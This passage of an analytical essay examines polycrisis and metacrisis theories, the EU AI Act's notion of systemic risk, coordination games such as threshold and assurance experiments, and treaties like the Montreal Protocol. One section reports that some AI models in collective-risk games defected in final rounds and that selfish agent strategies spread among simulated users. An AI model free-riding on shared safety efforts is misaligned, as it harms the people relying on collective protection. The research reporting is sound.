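Schmachtenberger's answer is a "third attractor". *Metacrisis*, an overview of the movement, describes this as a civilisation with both inner wisdom and the capacity to coordinate across the planet. He wants it to grow out of existing practices, such as Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. Officials and volunteers there have used Polis, a program in which people vote on one another's statements. It groups participants by how they vote and picks out the statements that win support in every group. In 2015 it helped them find rules for Uber that most sides could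 accept.

The settlement of the taxi dispute is encouraging, but an attractor has to pull a system back when it strays. If every state has given up a weapon and one secretly builds it, that state may gain an advantage, and the others may feel forced to follow. Cooperation of this kind is unstable. Schmachtenberger would have to show what would keep states from gaining by cheating when no authority is powerful enough to punish every cheat, and metacrisis writers seldom propose specific policies.

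### Too many meanings

The most common complaint about this vocabulary is that it is vague. "Polycrisis" became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023, where the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed it as "just history happening". Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a “polycrisis”?*, is more sympathetic but doubts that the word is useful. He observes that a major war, a pandemic, inflation and democracies turning inward also describe the world of a century ago. He suspects that much of the talk of polycrisis is really about climate change, and he worries that diagrams in which everything connects to everything else will make people feel helpless.

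His best objection is to the concept's assumption that crises generally make one another worse. If the systems are too complex to predict, why expect their interactions to be harmful? In 2022 China's lockdowns damaged its economy, but the fall in Chinese demand also restrained inflation elsewhere. Russia cut energy exports to Europe that winter, but unusually warm weather, which climate change had probably made more likely, helped Europeans cope.

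Polycrisis researchers can reply that they have defined their terms, but the definitions shift. In 2022 researchers at the Cascade Institute in Canada required crises in at least three systems, while the 2024 model by Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and their co-authors requires only two. Writers also disagree on what to count. Bieler (2026), in *Dissecting the Polycrisis, Charting the Conceptual Terrain of Enquiry*, mentions an account in which the European Union has had two polycrises, one beginning with its debt crisis in 2009 and the other with COVID-19. Palley (2026), in *Capitalism and the polycrisis*, lists six crises and accepts that the choice is a matter of judgement.

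Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues (2025), in *More than a buzzword?*, asked 50 experts what they understood by "polycrisis". They used Q-methodology, in which participants rank a set of statements and researchers look for groups of people with similar rankings. They found four distinct views. In all four, polycrisis is a real phenomenon that crosses borders and sectors, but the experts disagreed about what drives it and how to govern it, which are the two things a policymaker would most want to know.

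The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since people who work on a subject rarely call it an empty buzzword. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* plausibly attributes the disagreement to the word becoming popular as a policy slogan before scholars tried to turn it into a concept. The researchers themselves warn that careless use could make it a "catch-all cliché".

"Metacrisis" is worse off because writers disagree about its root cause. According to *Metacrisis*, the philosopher of education Zak Stein locates the underlying problem in how each generation teaches the next. The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst blame liberalism. Nate Hagens, a former financier, emphasises the economy's growing dependence on a temporary supply of fossil energy. In a later book, Stein and two co-authors diagnose a "global intimacy disorder". All of these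 might contribute, but they can't all be the root cause. Schmachtenberger's own list of causes is open-ended. In *Critical Factors* he adds short-term decision-making and broken feedback loops to his examples of generator functions, and ends with "etc." If he can add a new cause whenever a danger doesn't fit, no danger can count as evidence against the theory.

Critics can fairly call "metacrisis" and much of the talk at Davos vague, but that objection is weak against a term like common-cause failure, which engineers can define in one line and put into a formula.

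### A vague term becomes law

Loose definitions do more harm in a law than in a speech. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But the risk must also be specific to those capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

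In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh find three possible readings of the word "specific". Suppose old models help someone making a biological weapon slightly and the newest ones help a great deal, while both are equally biased when they advise employers on hiring.

| A risk is specific if ... | Help with a biological weapon | Biased hiring advice |
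|---|---|---|
| only the most advanced models pose that kind of risk | Not systemic | Not systemic |
| the most advanced models make it much greater | Systemic | Not systemic |
| it comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if others share them | Systemic | Systemic |

The three lawyers and philosophers would like the law to cover biased hiring, but they conclude that the rest of the Act favours the middle reading. Oddly, this means a model can stop posing a systemic risk because somebody releases a better one, even if just as many people still use it. An older model that advises thousands of employers may never count as a systemic risk, although its errors would reach all of them at once. In finance, systemic risk refers to failures that spread between institutions, whereas the AI Act ties it to the abilities of a single model.

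Another problem is that lawyers can argue about what counts as an effect on the EU market. A flood of false information, for example, could damage an election without much effect on trade. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh favour a broad reading in which the market includes the rights that EU law protects.

A code of practice published in 2025 clarified the duties by naming four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies now have a better idea of what to test for. But because regulators needed something companies could check, they ended up with a list of hazards, the approach that systems-level researchers were trying to move away from.

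A systems-level framing can be made precise enough for law if legislators choose a property of the system that they can count. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act applies its rules on systemic risk to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This threshold is easy to understand, and it measures reach, which affects how far a failure can spread.

### Where did capitalism go?

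Critics on the left object instead that talk of interacting crises hides the people and arrangements that cause them. In *The mirage of polycrisis*, Cant (2025) criticises Adam Tooze, the economic historian who popularised the term "polycrisis". Tooze wrote that a problem becomes a crisis when it "challenges our ability to cope". Cant asks who "we" are, and answers that Tooze views the world from the position of the state.

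Cant compares the picture that systems-level analysis produces to a spider's web with the state in the middle. The analyst records every threat that reaches the state and how the threats amplify one another, but does not ask what produced them. The natural remedy is then to keep the existing order stable. Cant believes that class relations under capitalism produce the threats. If so, stabilising the existing order protects their source.

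Bieler also accuses polycrisis researchers of describing symptoms rather than causes. He traces recent events to four deeper crises, in capitalism, gender relations, race relations and ecology. On his account, the 2008 crash was a symptom of overaccumulation, meaning more capital than its owners can invest profitably, and the COVID-19 pandemic resulted from capitalism's expansion into nature. Palley similarly thinks the world's problems come from the system they share, capitalism, rather than from separate faults.

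Albert (2025), in *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis*, accepts much of this. Lawrence and his co-authors list climate change, the energy transition and AI as separate stresses, although the pursuit of profit has shaped all three. But Albert calls capitalism the dominant driver, not the root of everything. States also arm themselves because no authority stands above them, and racism and patriarchy are older than capitalism.

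He also thinks that Marxists need to study interactions. A government that builds wind farms and electric cars to replace fossil fuels will need more minerals, and mining them can harm people who live nearby. A movement that wants both lower growth and smaller armies has to explain what happens if a hostile neighbour wants neither. Knowing that capitalism contributed to a problem doesn't settle questions like these.

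The Soviet Union is the hardest case to explain for anyone who blames capitalism alone. It abolished private ownership of industry, yet by the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 nuclear warheads and the world's largest biological weapons programme. Its irrigation schemes also dried up most of the Aral Sea. A Marxist could answer that the Soviet Union armed itself against capitalist enemies. That may be true, but then rivalry between states is also part of the explanation, and that rivalry doesn't explain what happened to the Aral Sea.

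The critics are right that many studies of polycrisis leave out ownership and profit. Researchers can correct this by including both among the causes, but the critics haven't shown that any one cause makes the others unnecessary to the explanation.

### Agents of doom

Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued in a 2021 article that a few powerful institutions create most of the danger, because nobody else has the resources. *Who shapes global risk* summarises his case. The United States and Russia hold almost 90% of all nuclear weapons. 28 companies produce and maintain the American ones, and the president can order their use without anyone else's consent. Six countries hold 80% of the world's fossil-fuel reserves. Such institutions often keep the profits while everyone shares the risk, and some have hidden what they knew, as fossil-fuel companies did about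 global warming.

Kemp's view conflicts with the common fear of lone fanatics, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled biological attacks as a series of steps, each of which can fail. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a lone attacker has a 10% chance of completing each one while a state laboratory has an 80% chance. The lone attacker would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts and the laboratory about once in three. Even if 10,000 lone attackers each tried once, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them succeeded.

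These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the comparison could change. If technology raised the lone attacker's chance at each step from 10% to 20%, about three of the same 10,000 attackers could be expected to succeed. Kemp is probably right about who can do the most damage today, but it would be risky to assume that this will last. However, the model does not estimate how many people would try. Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman searched the literature in 2023 and found no terrorist group with both the will and the means to destroy humanity.

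One objection is that the danger comes from the people who run these institutions, and would go away if somebody else ran them. Kemp thinks that personality matters. Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, reports Kemp's argument that hierarchies built on domination tend to promote psychopaths, narcissists and manipulators. But this is itself a systems-level explanation, because if the hierarchy selects such people, removing one of them will usually make room for another.

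A change of leader sometimes matters a great deal. The Soviet Union had much the same rivals before and after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, but he agreed to arms cuts that his predecessors had refused. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. But the rivalry outlasted him, as the expiry of New START shows.

Kemp's argument is a useful corrective to the idea that "we" all create the danger. A person who drives to work is less to blame than a company that funds climate misinformation. The argument also gives reformers some hope, because a government can regulate 28 companies more easily than it can change the habits of eight billion people. But it can't replace the study of incentives, because those companies would still have customers and rivals under new management.

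### What would count against the theory?

Schmachtenberger writes in *Critical Factors* that current methods can't forecast how several complex systems and fast-changing technologies will interact. He also considers catastrophe inevitable unless the generator functions change. Both claims can be true, just as an engineer can know that a boiler without a safety valve will eventually burst without knowing when. But the engineer's knowledge comes from the many boilers that have burst, and there has been only one global civilisation to observe.

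A useful systems-level theory should predict something that a specialist on a single hazard wouldn't. The most obvious such prediction is that crises will coincide more often than their separate frequencies suggest. As a hypothetical example, severe food and financial crises might coincide in 1% of years if they were independent, but in 3% because the two systems are connected.

| In 50 years | Independent (1% a year) | Connected (3% a year) |
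|---|---|---|
| **No coincidence** | 61% | 22% |
| **Exactly one** | 31% | 34% |
| **Two or more** | 9% | 44% |

Fifty years without a coincidence would favour independence by less than three to one. Two or more coincidences in that time would favour connection by about five to one, and a single one would be almost no evidence either way. Five hundred years of records would distinguish the two theories much better, but they would go back to 1526, when the world economy was very different from today's. Catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity are far rarer than crises like these, so no record of them will ever be long enough to distinguish the theories.

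Researchers can do better with smaller claims about mechanisms, because such claims can be tested and found wrong. The theory of common-cause failure predicts that an error shared by many parts will do more damage than isolated errors, and Yu and colleagues found this in their teams of AI agents. Homer-Dixon argued for decades that scarce resources would lead to more violence, but Drezner reports that scholars who tested this found little support for it.

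History offers a larger sample, though of states ending rather than of existential catastrophes. Wismayer describes Kemp's data on 300 states over the past five thousand years. A state's risk of ending rose for about its first 200 years and then stayed high. In almost every case, signs of growing inequality, such as wider differences in house size, came before the decline.

Even if inequality grew before most past collapses, how much this should worry an unequal society today depends on how often inequality also grew in states that survived. Suppose that a state has a 10% chance of collapsing in the next century and that inequality grows before 95% of collapses. If inequality also grows in 80% of the centuries without a collapse, observing it raises the estimated chance of collapse only to about 12%. If it grows in just 20% of them, the estimate rises to about 35%. Studies of collapses alone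 can't distinguish these two cases, because that requires equally careful data on the states that survived.

The end of a state is also a poor proxy for the death of its people. Kemp's own evidence shows that many did better afterwards. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people were about eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and people around the Mediterranean began to grow taller again once it had declined. A collapse today could be much deadlier, as Kemp believes, but his reasons concern modern weapons and dependence on modern systems, so they can't be tested against the ancient record.

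Simulations let researchers run history more than once. The best-known example is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which simulated feedback among population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Its defenders say that later data have followed its projections. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington found that two of the model's scenarios fitted the data about equally well. One ends in collapse, and in the other new technology prevents it. The two scenarios differ little until about now, so we can't tell which one we are in from half a century of agreement with the data.

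Expert judgement is easier to obtain than to check. The 50 experts in the study by Delannoy and colleagues gave their views on what polycrisis means, which isn't evidence that they can predict one. A fairer way to test them would be to ask each January which crises will worsen or relieve which others that year, and how likely each effect is. Specialists on single hazards could forecast the same events for comparison. If the experts who study interactions were more accurate over several years, their approach would deserve some trust, at least for moderate crises.

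The objection currently seriously weakens the claim that civilisation must destroy itself unless it changes fundamentally, because only a very long and safe future could refute that claim. It is a much weaker objection to research on how particular failures spread.

### Smallpox, asteroids and the ozone layer

A systems-level explanation of catastrophe can be true and still be a poor guide to action, and work on individual hazards has had major successes. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. Health workers learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, which took far less vaccine than covering whole populations. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost roughly $300 million, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported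 it while the Cold War continued.

Asteroid detection has gone well too. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and by about 2011 it had. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Astronomers have still found fewer than half of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, which could destroy a city or a region.

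Proponents of systemic change can fairly say that these were favourable cases, because asteroids don't adapt to detection and no industry makes money from smallpox. Eradicating smallpox also left a latent risk. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today have no immunity, and the Soviet Union went on producing the virus as a weapon. Rivalry between states continues and might bring the disease back.

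The ozone layer is a harder test, because companies did profit from the chemicals that were destroying it. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Palley cites a report in which humanity has crossed seven of nine safe limits for the planet, and ozone is one of the two exceptions. The states were still rivals and the firms still sought profit when they solved this problem. Some of the replacement chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases, as Schmachtenberger might have expected, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

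A rough calculation helps compare the two approaches. Suppose that a new dangerous technology appears every ten years and that specialists need 40 years to bring each one under control, so about four are uncontrolled at any time. If each carries a 0.1% annual risk of collapse, the total risk over a century is about 33%. Controlling each technology in 20 years would cut this to 18%, and so would slowing the arrival of new ones to one every 20 years. In this sketch, the choice between the approaches depends on which is easier.

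Schmachtenberger's case is stronger if new dangers arrive faster and faster. If a new one appears every five years and control does not improve, the century's risk rises to about 55%. Specialists would have to work faster and faster to keep the risk from rising. That is a good reason to look for changes that affect many dangers at once, but his proposals are extremely demanding. He wants an economy that no longer needs growth, an end to win-lose competition, and a new philosophy of choice.

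Kemp's proposals are more concrete. Wismayer reports that Kemp would cap personal wealth at $10 million, make companies and states pay for the damage they cause, and give major decisions to juries of randomly chosen citizens. Kemp is almost sure that 100 randomly chosen Americans would have refused to test the atomic bomb in 1945. They might have, if physicists had told them the test had a small chance of igniting the atmosphere. But in August of that year, 85% of Americans polled by Gallup approved of dropping the bomb on Japanese cities. Respondents were judging the bomb's use after the fact, not deciding whether to test it, but their answers give little reason to think the public wanted restraint.

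Whole societies do sometimes change. Slavery was very profitable and older than any modern industry, yet campaigners began organising against it in London in 1787, and by 1888 it had been abolished across the Americas. But this took a century, as well as a civil war in the United States, and people facing engineered viruses may have less time.

The best argument for specific work is that partial success still helps. Finding half of the dangerous asteroids gives warning of half of them, whereas persuading half of the world's powers to leave an arms race may achieve nothing if the others continue. But some changes to incentives also help when only some countries adopt them. A country that makes its chemical companies liable for accidents, or requires its laboratories to insure themselves, will make its people safer even if no other country follows. The objection about guidance therefore succeeds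 only against proposals that need almost everyone to change together.

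## Which coordination problems are hard, and why

One country could deflect an asteroid and save everyone, but no country can stop global warming by itself, because separate efforts combine differently in the two cases. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) observed that economists usually treated the supply of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, and he described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, as when each family on a low island maintains its own stretch of the sea wall. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides.

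In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett similarly sorts the problems that states face. Asteroid defence depends on the single best effort. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries.

### How efforts combine

Suppose ten countries can each make an effort that costs 2. If the benefit depends on total effort, and each effort is worth 1 to every country, a country that acts spends 2 to get 1. So none of them acts, although each would be 8 better off if all did. If the benefit depends on the weakest link, ten efforts are worth 10 to each country, while nine are worth nothing. A country that expects the others to act will act too, because holding back would save it 2 but lose it 10. If the benefit depends on the best single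 effort, one effort is worth 10 to every country and further efforts add nothing. Each country would act if nobody else were going to, but would rather leave it to another.

Waiting for another country to act can be dangerous. If the countries can't talk and each acts with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is 4% with two countries and 17% with ten. But states can talk, and a rich one may pay for the work itself, as the United States has for most asteroid detection.

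Hirshleifer concluded that people tend to provide too little of a public good in all three cases, but that the shortfall is smallest under the weakest-link rule and largest under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly support this ranking, but it still depends on the payoffs. In the example above, one country might well pay for asteroid defence even though nobody would cut emissions.

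The good news about weakest links also assumes that every player can do its part. If each of 190 countries has an independent 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 15%.

Cutting emissions is almost purely a total-effort problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Preventing the release of engineered pathogens is mostly a weakest-link problem, because a virus from the least careful laboratory could reach everyone. After a release, designing a vaccine depends on the best single effort, while vaccinating billions of people depends on everyone's combined effort.

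Frontier AI is also mixed. Avoiding a disaster depends on the least careful of the few companies that could cause one, while a reliable alignment method might need only one inventor, provided the others adopted it. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, where the lowest effort counts most but the other efforts help too. This model seems to fit both AI and pathogens better than the pure weakest-link model. For example, a country with good disease surveillance can contain some outbreaks that began in a careless country.

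Pathogens and AI differ from the island's sea wall in a more important way. A family that neglects its stretch of wall saves some work but then gets flooded. A company that neglects safety may win the market, and a terrorist may want to cause a catastrophe. So although everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor, as in a weakest-link problem, the companies may still have the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma.

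### The assurance game

A country free-rides when it benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing. Barrett, in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, points out that a country may also hold back because it has no assurance that others will act. In an assurance game, this lack of assurance is the only obstacle, because each player prefers to cooperate if the others will and not to if they won't.

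An experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, shows how a threshold for disaster can create such a game. Ten players each have €31 and can buy up to 20 chips for a common pool. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool pays each player €0.05, but if the pool holds fewer than 150 chips, everyone loses €15. A fair share is therefore 15 chips, which cost €6. For a player who gives either a fair share or nothing, the earnings are:

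| | The other nine give 15 each | The other nine give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold of 150: give 15** | €32.50 | €10.75 |
| **Threshold of 150: give nothing** | €22.75 | €16.00 |
| **No threshold: give 15** | €32.50 | €25.75 |
| **No threshold: give nothing** | €37.75 | €31.00 |

Without a threshold, a player earns more by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a threshold, a player who expects the others to give earns €9.75 more by giving too. The threat of disaster deters free-riding, so nobody needs to punish it. As Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". This works only if the disaster would cost each player more than the net €5.25 saved by skipping a fair share, so a loss of €4 each wouldn't deter anyone.

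Everyone giving nothing is also stable, because a lone giver loses €5.25. A player should therefore give only if the chance that all nine others will give is at least 35%. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 89% likely to give. Trust is harder in a larger group, even when nobody wants to cheat, because with 99 others and the same gains and losses, each would have to be about 99% likely to give.

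### Six players and a climate fund

The best-known threshold experiment is *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If a group's account reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

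| Chance of losing everything | Average each player keeps if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A player who gives a fair share in a successful group keeps €20 for certain. At a risk of 10%, a player who gives nothing keeps €36 on average, so the groups that missed the target weren't being foolish. At 50%, both strategies leave a player with €20 on average. The result at 90% is troubling because half the groups still failed, even though a fair share in a successful group leaves a player with five times the average from giving nothing. Most of these groups missed the target by a small amount, so their members gave nearly all the money needed and still faced the risk.

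### When nobody knows where the edge is

Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know exactly how much they need, unlike Milinski's players, who did. They had 400 students in Magdeburg play the game with the chips in 40 groups of ten. Before buying any chips, the players each proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, though neither was binding. In some groups the threshold was 150 chips. In others it could be anything from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had paid. The loss for missing the threshold was either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20.

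| What was uncertain | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **Size of the loss** | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Threshold** | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Both** | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups were likely to fail when they didn't know the threshold at which disaster would begin, whereas not knowing how bad the disaster would be did no harm. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of safety, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. Players in these groups had pledged more than those who knew the threshold, but where only the threshold was uncertain, they delivered about half of what they had pledged.

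Once the players have used up their cheap chips, which bring the pool to 100, every further chip costs €1. With the threshold equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the €0.05 each player receives for every chip. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the group gains €2. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, they would have been safe and earned €30 each, against €16 if nobody gave. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) describes such cases, in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe they would all like to avoid.

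Uncertainty about the threshold can remove the incentive to buy chips. If the threshold lies in a range w chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 price only when w is less than about 16. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line and found behaviour very sensitive to it. No group avoided disaster when the range was 20 chips wide or more, but four groups in ten avoided it when the range was 10 chips wide.

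Hurlstone, White and Newell repeated the test in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), with Milinski's ten rounds, 40 groups of six and $40 per player. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided disaster 90% of the time, while groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance of avoiding it. Some groups that started with the wide range received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing the range to $84–156 didn't help (38%), but narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%. With ten groups per version, that increase could be luck.

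Giving 42% was close to the best plan for the group as a whole, which was to give about $107 and accept a 56% chance of disaster. The groups gave $101 on average. Complete safety would have cost the players everything they had because the range was so wide. They did worse by their own interests after the precise warning. They could have been certain of safety for $132, or $22 each, but only two groups in ten paid it. Most aimed for $120, which left an even chance of disaster.

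### AI agents in the same game

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five AI models from different companies play Milinski's game at risks ranging from zero to certainty. Playing against copies of themselves, four of the five contributed roughly a fair share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. Three could usually identify the better-paying strategy when asked separately, but they went on contributing the same amount. These results suggest that the models cooperated more out of habit than in response to the risk.

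When a group has to reach a shared target, a safety margin is useful even among players who mean well. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which usually gave nothing in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the others had given exactly enough. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave slightly more than a fair share, could still reach the target with the same partner.

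Users may also abandon cooperative agents for ones that earn more. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for a similar game, some selfish and some meant to serve the group. They then simulated users who copied high earners. In groups of 64, about 91% of users ended up with selfish strategies. On a scale from the worst outcome (0%) to the best (100%), these groups scored 23%, against 57% for groups of four. The agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate, so agents that could negotiate or build a reputation might do better.

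### Risks whose danger point is unknown

The technologies that worry people most are like the version of the experiment with the hidden threshold. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must become before people could lose control of it, or how many laboratories can work with dangerous viruses before one of them starts a pandemic. Each company can believe, often correctly, that its own next step is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If the experiments are a guide, warnings of catastrophe won't be enough to stop the company from taking that step. The experiments also suggest that researchers might help more by finding where the threshold lies than by determining whether crossing it would kill a tenth of humanity or everyone.

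But the students were playing for €30, and the result could be different for governments whose survival is at stake. By the arithmetic above, if the loss were €1,500 instead of €15, the range of possible thresholds could be nearly 1,600 chips wide before free-riding became profitable. Leaders who expected to die in the disaster might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty about the threshold, though no laboratory can test this. But leaders, unlike laboratory players, can doubt that the danger is real, and they may expect enormous profits from going ahead.

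The players also have equal power. Some experiments vary their wealth. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version of Milinski's game with starting sums from €20 to €60, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* examines the disproportionate contributions of poorer players. But a rich player in these games can't threaten a poor one, cut off its trade or invade it. According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepts that real negotiations are much more complex but is convinced that the game captures the basic interaction. He may be right, and if so, the differences between versions of the game are probably a better guide to the real world than the success rates.

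### Devices that change the game

Public pressure does little on its own. In another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, described in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, players who could name and shame one another pledged more but gave barely more than they would have otherwise. Other mechanisms change what players gain or lose.

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. It solves the assurance problem, because no country has to act alone. It can also deal with free-riding, but only if the minimum is high. In the example of the ten countries, each country that acts loses 2 and brings every country, itself included, a gain of 1. If the treaty requires all ten, each country chooses between gaining 8 with the treaty and nothing without it. If it requires only six and six join, members gain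 4 each and outsiders gain 6, so every country would rather be an outsider.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost all environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause, which means they take effect only once enough countries join. In its experiments, the clause worked very well when everyone was needed. When a smaller group would have been enough, players often blocked agreements that would have paid them, perhaps because they resented the free-riders. The clause also does nothing about a country that joins and then breaks the rules.

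Conditional commitments can remove the temptation to cheat as well as the fear of acting alone. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided promise leads to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, two firms each earn 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush, while a firm that rushes alone earns 4. If A promises to be careful whatever happens, B rushes and earns 4. If A commits to being careful only when B does the same, B earns 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing.

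The same idea can work in larger groups. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes commitments that execute automatically, such as a commitment to match the average contribution of the other players, rounded down. Suppose ten players each contribute 10, and then one drops to zero. The other nine cut their contributions to 8, then 7, and so on until nobody gives anything, so the free-rider has nothing to exploit. But if the contributions are safety precautions, a single cheat, or one false report of cheating, would remove everybody's protection.

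The players must also be able to read one another's commitments, which for AI agents may mean revealing their source code. People who bind themselves lose the chance to correct mistakes. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 460 people, some of whom programmed an agent to play a threshold game for them. The agents contributed more often but less precisely. When players could choose among five amounts per round, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, a significantly higher share than among groups that used agents.

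Side payments solve the problem of a player who would lose by cooperating or can't afford to. If securing a laboratory would cost its country 10 and be worth 2 to that country and 50 to the rest of the world, any payment between 8 and 50 leaves both sides better off. Side payments suit weakest-link dangers, where everyone's safety depends on the least protected country, which may be poor. But the countries that should pay may each wait for another to do it, and a country that can get paid to reduce a danger has a reason to exaggerate it.

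Trade penalties directly reduce the payoff from free-riding. Suppose the two firms are countries, and a careful country can impose a penalty of 1.5 on a rival that rushes. Rushing alone then earns 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from being careful. If both rush, neither can penalize the other. The penalty therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a minimum-participation clause could supply the assurance. Barrett and Dannenberg credit trade restrictions with enforcing the agreement that protects the ozone layer.

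But the threat has to be believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. For example, a country that makes most of the world's advanced chips would know that a trade ban against it would badly hurt the countries that imposed it.

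## Agreements, verification and deterrence

Governments can't punish a country for breaking an agreement unless they detect the violation, and even then they may not dare to punish a powerful country. They faced both problems with three treaties to limit nuclear material, biological weapons and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaties had very different results, mostly because cheating was easier to detect in some cases than in others and because some countries gained more from cooperating.

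### A treaty that suited its members

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol initially required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments required a complete phase-out.

The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had good reason to cut them even if nobody else did, so it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency estimated that making the same cuts alone would still bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed international limits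 from 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes.

Poorer countries had less to gain from joining the Montreal Protocol, so it gave them ten extra years to comply. A fund that rich countries set up in 1990 has paid out roughly $4 billion to help them switch to substitutes for CFCs and similar chemicals. The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. Every state in the United Nations eventually joined.

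Cheating is fairly easy to detect because anyone can measure CFCs in the air without the emitting country's permission. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

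### Counting plutonium

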